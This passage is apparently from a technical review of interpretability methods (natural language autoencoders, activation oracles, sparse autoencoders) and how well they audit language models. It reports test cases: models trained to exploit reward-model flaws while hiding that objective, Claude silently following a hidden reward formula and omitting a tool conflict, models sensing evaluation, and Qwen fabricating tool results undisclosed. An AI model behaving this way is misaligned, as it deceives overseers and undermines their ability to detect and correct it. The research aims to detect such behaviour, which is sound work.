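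FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average. If the average guess has an error of 0.8 and the NLA has a loss of 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The average guess does better than an error of 1 because activations tend to share a common component, and the FVE gives no credit for reproducing that component alone.

The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, which in the example corresponds to a loss of 0.32 to 0.16. Their reconstructions therefore miss between a fifth and two fifths of the variance, either because the description omits information or because the reconstructor can't use what the description contains. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, adding another 0.1 takes about 9,000 more steps.

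FVE is useful for tracking one NLA through training but less useful for comparing NLAs of different models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of three Claude models throughout, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information known to be in the text. FVE also doesn't measure what fraction of a description's statements are true.

A description can identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev independently developed a similar verbalizer and reconstructor. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates in 95.7 percent of cases. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back works. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

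NLAs take far more computation to train than activation oracles. For Gemma-3-27B, joint training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 576 GPU-hours (1.5 days on two eight-GPU machines), excluding the warm start. The activation oracle for Llama-3.3-70B, a model more than twice as large, took 90 GPU-hours on a newer type of GPU.

An NLA also takes a lot of compute to use, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing one activation per token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer conversations impractical. In practice, users have to choose which tokens to examine and may miss the important ones. An SAE needs only a matrix multiplication and a threshold per activation.

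With more computation, a user can have the verbalizer write several descriptions of the same activation and keep the one with the lowest reconstruction error. The improvement over a single description would be a lower bound on the amortization gap, as with the refinement steps for image explainers. But ten descriptions would take about 5,000 tokens, and the one with the lowest error may not be the most truthful.

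An NLA's verbalizer can also be the starting point for an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers from several stages of NLA training on LatentQA's questions, and all of them did better than a plain copy of the target model given the same questions. But more NLA training did not always help, and pretraining on nearby text often worked just as well with less computation. They conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical route to a good oracle. However, an NLA needs no question, so it can mention something nobody thought to ask about, and its answer can't be suggested by a question's wording.

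## Do these explanations help anyone discover or predict a model's behavior?

The two main tests of an explanation's usefulness are whether it helps an investigator find a hidden trait in a model, such as a secret motive or the effect of faulty training data, and whether it helps someone predict what a change to the prompt will do. Explanations in words have sometimes helped with discovery, but they didn't help with prediction in the largest test of it.

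### Audits of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the most obvious cue in the prompt was the word "vodka". The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

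This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples of this kind. They strongly support the hypothesis, although retraining the model without them would test it more directly.

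In another case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active on the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the model had probably registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

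In another check, Opus had to give a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty, then converted the edit into a change in the activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. This is more convincing than the rabbit and mouse example, where the edit contained the word the model then used. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

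NLA descriptions can also contain signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports such signs on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The signs became rarer when researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and tended to do so when they made the prompts more realistic. The percentages are useful only for comparisons, because a conversation counts if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens refers to a test, and because in one experiment the method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

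Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, question how much NLAs contribute to such discoveries. They described four behaviors from the NLA study to two older Claude models, left out the causes and asked for five possible explanations, repeating this ten times. Both models put the precomputed answer first every time. The faulty training data was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six by Opus 4.5. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have picked out the details that mattered. An investigator would also still have to find out which guess is right, and the early references to Russian helped with that.

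### A model with a known secret

In an auditing game, researchers plant a trait in a model and challenge investigators to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), the trait was a hidden objective of exploiting supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model's training text included invented research about 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. Three of four human teams uncovered the objective, using SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behavior and analysis of the training data.

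Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI agent as the investigator and a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target model. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew about the flaws as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate. Without access to the target model's training data, agents won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

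In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but nothing about reward models, and they did not reliably raise the success rate in any version of the game. The SAE had learned from ordinary text that did not include the invented research, so it had little chance to develop the right feature. The NLA also trained on ordinary text, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, which had already learned from the research. Auditors of a real model can likewise start the verbalizer as a copy of that model.

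The choice of layer also helped, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. When the agent could search the text that contained the invented research, it often found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

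### Activation oracles and planted traits

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues tested their explainers on several kinds of planted secret. In the Taboo test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The explainer named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, a model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal. The explainer identified them 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the best earlier method of this kind. The explainer also had to identify the subject of a model's extra training, such as risky financial advice, from the resulting change in its activations. It did about as well as an existing method.

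These results took only one question to the oracle, while the earlier methods needed more elaborate procedures. But the oracle's answers are often wrong, and it gives one even when it has little information. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to check and fabricated details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation.

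*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI agent that could only chat with the model found the behavior 35.5 percent of the time. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts and collect the responses, which raised the success rate to 52–58 percent.

The benefit of tools that use a model's internals, including activation oracles and SAEs, depended on how the model had been trained. These tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. When the training against confessing was more effective, they lowered success by about 4 percentage points. Some individual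 gains were still large. For opposition to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs without tools, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, though two of the prompt-writing tools reached 15.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this dependence on training more closely in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average. They identified it 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the outputs of another model with the quirk, and 10.8 percent of the time when the researchers had worked it into a stage of the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real traits develop. Good results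 on planted traits may therefore overstate how well oracles would do on natural ones, although these models had only about a billion parameters.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline called CHIVE to test explanations of natural behavior. It runs a target model on prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs afterward.

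In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so it had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

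Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. The labels therefore don't depend on whether the investigator explained the behavior correctly. The false claims look plausible at first because they come from edits the investigator thought worth trying.

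A separate language model then estimates the probability that each claim is true. In the baseline, it gets only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table shows the AUC for three such predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
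| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. Allowing more calls or reading more tokens per call didn't help. The result was the same when the target model was Qwen3-8B, with or without visible reasoning.

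The tools did influence the predictors. The NLA changed Opus's answer on about 13 percent of claims, usually toward "no effect". As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that worked and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't, so the changes roughly canceled out.

In an earlier run, Gemma had filled in a request for a Twitch channel with "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. The descriptions helped in another case, where Gemma had misexplained a code fragment. They showed a memorized association unrelated to the surrounding code, and the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake with the fragment alone.

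Descriptions like these rarely connect a cause to its effect. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 claims about edits that did change the behavior. The NLA's output explicitly identified the edited part of the prompt as the cause for only three of them (0.6 percent). Reading every token of the conversation, instead of only those the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2 percent. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of the effective edits and 30 percent of the ineffective ones. But the predictor could already get almost all of that information from the conversation, and adding the clues raised its AUC by only 0.001.

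### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and trained it to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change its behavior. Li and colleagues' explainers learned in a similar way. The data for Qwen3-8B came from about 28,000 investigations, which cost $26,000 in total. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from investigations it had carried out on itself.

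Both models became much better at judging new claims, including claims about simulated safety tests unlike the training conversations. Their AUC came within 0.03 of what Opus 4.8 achieved from the same conversations. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer, a kind of question absent from training. When the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, the untrained Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. After training, it predicted a change in 82 percent of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9 percent of those where it hadn't. It did less well with hints in multiple-choice questions, where its false-alarm rate was still 53 percent.

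The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same claims about one of them, the other learned to predict that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with the same two models, though only for questions about hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. Training the models to write full explanations of their behavior was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

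### Knowledge that a model does not report

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA can reveal information that a model has picked up from a text but can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

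This result is surprising because a few short descriptions contain much less information than the full text. The NLA's descriptions seem to include information that Qwen uses to predict text but that doesn't normally appear in its output. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions would probably give it less new information.

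The NLA could also reveal some fabrications. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing it. Some of the NLA's descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 percent of honest passages triggered a false alarm.

Longer training did not always make the NLAs more useful. All of the main scores rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing Taboo words and concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. But they got worse at showing how Qwen might have solved a math problem without writing out its reasoning, and at indicating when a book was written. The reconstructions improved throughout, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to when training should stop. Details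 that help rebuild an activation may have replaced others that an auditor would care about more.

The scores for the blogger's age and for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed roughly flat after the early gains. Bazzani and Mossing tried giving activations from more layers and positions to the verbalizer and briefly rewarding it for true claims. These changes improved most of the other scores but not these two.

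### Why did discovery and prediction turn out differently?

Karvonen and colleagues point to how planted traits show up in activations. If a Taboo model's activations contain "moon" but the conversation doesn't, the word stands out. In the `randomNum` example, the names and the mistake are both in the conversation, so a description can accurately mention both without giving the reader a reason to connect them.

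But the NLA also helped with the Russian answer, which was not a planted trait. Its descriptions there also contained something with no obvious source in the prompt. Descriptions may therefore help when they add something the reader couldn't get from the text, which depends partly on the reader. All three predictors in the main CHIVE comparison were strong models that may have inferred much of the tools' information from the conversation, so a weaker predictor might have gained more.

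Agents in the auditing games could also question the model and test their ideas, while CHIVE's predictors could only read. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because these would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. The baseline had the same restriction, so the restriction can't fully explain the lack of improvement. But it meant that CHIVE did not test the way auditors usually work, which is to get an idea from a description and then check it. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them.

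A more basic problem may be that activations carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. An activation is the result of processing one prompt, but the model's response to another depends on its weights. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this as a reason the score for misleading hints stopped improving.

The evidence that activations add little to what the conversation shows is still thin, because nobody had trained the tools in CHIVE to answer questions about edits. Explainers can learn to predict the results of some interventions, as Li and colleagues' explainers did. A fairer test would be to train an activation oracle on CHIVE's claims and compare it with a model that is trained on the same claims but sees only the conversation. If the oracle did no better, that would be much stronger evidence that the activations add little.

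## Does a verbal explanation report the target model or the explainer's own guess?

Suppose a target model reads a sentence about the United States. A verbalizer receives one of the resulting activations and a question about the country's currency, and answers "dollar". The activation may have contained the target model's own knowledge of the currency. The sentence may have mentioned dollars, in which case the verbalizer only had to recover the text from the activation. Or the verbalizer may have recovered only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge, since it is also a language model.

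Only the target model's knowledge would be privileged information, meaning information about the target that can't be learned from its input text alone. If verbalizers mostly repeat the input text or give their own guesses, that would help explain why they added nothing beyond the conversation in the CHIVE experiments.

### What the text alone can answer

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as what currency a country uses or what sport an athlete plays. (They are not the group that trained explainers on the results of experiments.) They gave activations to Patchscopes and to a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's data. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the input text and the question, but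 no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the six kinds of question.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The results varied by task, which the averages don't show. With Llama, the trained verbalizer was significantly better than the text-only model at identifying athletes' sports and positions, and significantly worse at identifying which country a food comes from. But the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which put the text-only model at a disadvantage because it tends to give longer answers.

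Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to use. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This method also averaged 0.64 with activations from the whole input. With a single activation, the average fell to about 0.3 because the rebuilt text was much less accurate. Patchscopes still scored slightly higher, but it makes one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and is scored as correct if any attempt is right. When limited to one attempt with activations from a single layer, it averaged about 0.1.

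This shows that a good score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information, but it doesn't prove that verbalizers work by recovering the text.

### People only the target model knows

Li and colleagues therefore built PersonaQA, a test about invented people. Each person has a home country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on made-up biographies and interviews containing these facts.

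In the first version, the facts fit what a person's name suggests. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a text-only model that had never encountered these people. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and the verbalizer's score for countries fell to 3 percent. It was reading activations from a target model that had learned the shuffled facts, but its answers matched the original facts better, so it was evidently guessing from the names. In the third version, both the people and the facts were entirely made up, and every method scored zero on every question.

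The zero is weaker evidence against the verbalizer than it seems, because the right answers in the fantasy version are invented and the verbalizer would have to produce a name it had never encountered. The shuffled version is fairer because its answers are ordinary foods and countries. Even there, the trained verbalizer averaged only 3.5 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the text-only model.

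In the opposite test, which is more worrying, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on a larger set of fantasy people, with at most ten possible answers to each question, and varied whether the target model knew about these people. The table shows average accuracy.

| Which models had learned the facts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

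The verbalizers did just as well when the target model contained no information about these people. Some of the correct answers must be luck, since a random choice among ten is right a tenth of the time and Patchscopes gets many attempts. But lucky guesses still come from the verbalizer, and a reader couldn't tell them from reports about the target.

### The reply from activation oracles

These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and a verbalizer trained on a narrow range of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own set of 100 invented people and more broadly trained verbalizers. The target model read only "My name is" and a name. The verbalizers had been trained on activations from the original model, before it learned about these people.

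Oracles for three open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly after full training, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, although versions with less varied training did about as well. The answers were not in the text, the oracles had never learned them, and shuffling had made the names useless as clues. Correct answers therefore had to come from the target model, apart from lucky guesses. The same reasoning applies to the secret words in the Taboo test.

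This refutes the strongest reading of the earlier results, that verbalizers can only repeat the text or their own knowledge. The low scores may be due as much to the target models as to the oracles. The targets answered open questions about the invented people with over 80 percent accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so an activation from a person's name may encode the facts only weakly. In the larger fantasy test, even a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only about 25 percent.

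In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B did better on some tests with NLA descriptions than with the text itself, which supports the same conclusion.

But these results don't show where a typical answer comes from. At 14 percent accuracy, about six answers in seven are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle invented a rationale about memorable brand names. The reply also doesn't show what an oracle does when it has a plausible answer of its own, as it usually does outside such tests.

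As a control, Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs for which the target and the verbalizer give different answers, then checking whether adding the target's activations changes the verbalizer's answer. If it doesn't, the verbalizer is probably relying on information learned in its own training.

### How much of an NLA's text is unsupported?

NLAs also make things up, even without being asked a question. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a passage stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the passage was giving someone's real name, but the names it offered were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

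A confabulation here is a claim that the source text does not support. Lek and colleagues had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text the target model had read. A second copy of the language model saw only the description. It answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The table shows the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

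| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | Right continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

More than three quarters of the claims lack support, yet the descriptions are enough to identify the continuation almost every time. This is possible because a wrong detail can still narrow down what comes next. For example, someone who reads three wrong names for a singer can tell that the text is about a person's name and pick the continuation that fits.

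Unsupported claims may also be true, because an activation may contain a correct expectation about the next words, or an inference about the author, that the preceding text doesn't support. The percentages are therefore better read as the share of claims that a reader can't confirm from the text than as the share that misdescribe the activation.

The studies differ on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for three Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models with the same method and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They combined these claims with writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences, into an index whose correlation with FVE was between 0.78 and 0.96. Both the index and FVE rise during training, so the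 correlation can't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The two studies used different target models and judges, so both findings could be right.

The descriptions became more informative during the same training. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a reader model who lent the book. They divided the probability it gave the right answer when it had the matching description by the probability it gave when it had the other text's description. The average logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. The matching description therefore made the right answer about two to three times as likely as the wrong description did at first, and about three to eleven times as likely later.

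### Information that squared error does not reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. In an NLA, the reconstructor has to commit to one activation, and the verbalizer's reward depends only on how close that guess is. Suppose the activation h is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1), and the reconstructor guesses a direction u. Both have length 1, so

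‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h · u.

Averaging over the activations that fit the description replaces h with their mean, μ. The best guess points the same way as μ, which gives

smallest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖.

Without a description, the four directions cancel, so μ is zero and the squared error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also cancel, so the error is still 2. Guessing "right", for instance, gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The description "right or up" is equally informative, since it also rules out two of the four directions, but μ is now (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71, and the error falls to 0.59.

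Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' proposed alternative, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. A description earns a reward if it makes this easier. Suppose the activation points right, and mixing it with an equal amount of noise has produced (0.5, 0.5). From the noisy copy alone, right and up are equally likely, and the best estimate is about (0.30, 0.30), with a squared error of 0.58. If the description is "horizontal", up is no longer possible, the estimate moves to (0.61, 0) and the error falls to 0.15. The reward adds up such improvements over many levels of noise. In this example, the total advantage of "horizontal" over an uninformative description is about ln 2, the value of halving the number of possibilities.

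The next table compares the two rewards. Writing defects are the average number per description.

| Target model and reward | Unsupported claims | Writing defects | Questions about the text | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, squared error | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 96.2% |
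| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, squared error | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 96.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA reduces unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points while losing almost no information about the text. On a test of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly better for Gemma and slightly worse for the other two models. Most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase in unsupported claims during training, leaving the rate near or below its level after the warm start.

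It's also unclear why the new reward helps. The four-direction example shows that squared error overlooks some true information, but not why an NLA would invent names. One possibility is that under squared error, a wrong but related name improves the score by bringing a single guess closer to the activation. The new reward instead scores a model of all the possible activations, and may penalize a description more for ruling out the real one. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't require claims to be supported by the text.

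### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld make a more general objection that would also apply to Flow-NLA. They imagine a description that places an activation at apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing a gentle way to break bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it, but an auditor wants the second part, which describes what the activation does.

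If the second part of the description were replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only if the new words moved the rebuilt vector. Otherwise, the false description would score as well as the true one. Even when the vector moves, the score depends on how close it is to the original, so truth matters only insofar as true words tend to bring it closer. Altering the activation could distinguish the two descriptions, because they predict different changes in the model's behavior.

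Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction of the vector more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take this to suggest that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the subject, and that true claims help most because they are the most closely related. They add that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing.

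The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on how strongly a description's truth correlates with how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measured this for a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï, its author, had another language model change a single claim in a description and leave almost everything else alone. For example, one description made nine claims, including that a user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Denamganaï then ran both versions through the NLA's own reconstructor and selected the one whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation.

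The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. It won only 60.2 percent of comparisons (standard error 6.7 points) with descriptions that differed from it in one claim, where chance is 50 percent. Changing two or four claims instead made little difference to the win rate.

The angles between the vectors show why. The reconstruction from an original description already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but mostly sideways, so it ends up hardly any farther from the target. On average, falsifying a claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting another conversation's description increased it by 23.86. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, far more than falsifying a claim did.

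The experiment covers one NLA, and the one-claim comparison uses only 35 conversations. The experiment's main weakness is the assumption that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of claims from the released NLA for the same target model were unsupported. Many of the edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case there is no reason to expect the original to do better. A test that changed only claims already confirmed by the text would be more convincing. The activation at that token may also not distinguish trademarks from copyright, and if it doesn't, no reconstructor could.

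### Which claims to trust, and how to get better ones

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes and treating the details with suspicion. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims about ordinary text. Broad claims, such as that a passage concerns the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The false details were usually related to the subject. For example, the NLA named a chronicle that a passage about Korean historical records did not mention.

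Repetition is another useful sign that a claim is true. In the NLA's explanations of the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. However, a mistaken association can also recur, because neighboring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all. Deleting a claim and measuring the effect on reconstruction also gives some information, but the results are too noisy to settle whether any single claim is true.

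These rules of thumb are based on claims that people can check against the text. Nobody knows whether the rules work equally well for claims about a model's plans or suspicions. Trusting themes over specific claims could also lead auditors to discount the detail that would expose a hidden objective.

A more direct remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accurate descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA for 50 more rounds after its first 500. In these added rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four continuations sampled from the target model, then scored each description from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raised the score, false ones lowered it a lot, and vague ones added almost nothing. This score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward, and reconstruction accounted for the rest.

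The additional training substantially increased the share of correct claims about the text. It also made the NLA less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the target's activations, though the other test scores changed little. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a verbalizer trained to avoid claims that the text doesn't support might learn to leave out such information. Its descriptions would then be more accurate about the input but less useful as reports on the target model. The experiment doesn't establish that this explains the drop in mentions, but other attempts to reduce confabulation should test for this effect.

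When Bazzani and Mossing used a penalty for false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The original NLA described a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell as coming from "UC Berkeley" and "Loyola Chicago". The penalized version called it an academic event, "likely university setting", which is less likely to be false but also less informative. The shorter training mostly avoided this, and the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

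During the short training, the judge could check a description only against the text and the sampled continuations. Claims about the target model's inner state did not affect the reward, so it did not directly train the verbalizer to make them accurate.

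## What happens to an explainer when the target model changes?

An explainer g learns from one version of the target model, f. When a developer replaces f with an updated version, f′, the explainer usually still runs, and its masks, feature lists or text look as sharp, short or fluent as before. But training made L(g(x); f, x) small on average, and the loss that now matters is L(g(x); f′, x).

Explainers that take only the target model's input give the same output before and after the update. For a given photograph, AHA returns the same ranking however f changes. SAEs and verbalizers take activations, so the update can change their output, but they still map each activation to what it meant in the old model.

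The risk also depends on the size of the update. Light fine-tuning, a short round of further training for a narrow purpose, may leave most activations nearly unchanged. Heavy retraining on trillions of tokens can change them throughout the network. A model from another family shares no learned weights with the old one.

### Masks and scores

The sunglasses experiment with AHA tested one planted shortcut in one classifier. It shows that a mask can become outdated, but not how often ordinary updates cause this.

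FastSHAP's correction can hide the problem. In the earlier example, the model's two input features had Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.15. Suppose an update makes the model ignore the first feature, so that it outputs 0.5 without the second feature and 0.9 with it. The true values are now 0 and 0.4. Before the correction, the old explainer still produces 0.2 and 0.1. Their sum is 0.1 less than the new model's total change of 0.4, so the correction adds 0.05 to each, which gives 0.25 and 0.15 again. These scores have the right sum for the new model, but they are still the old model's Shapley values.

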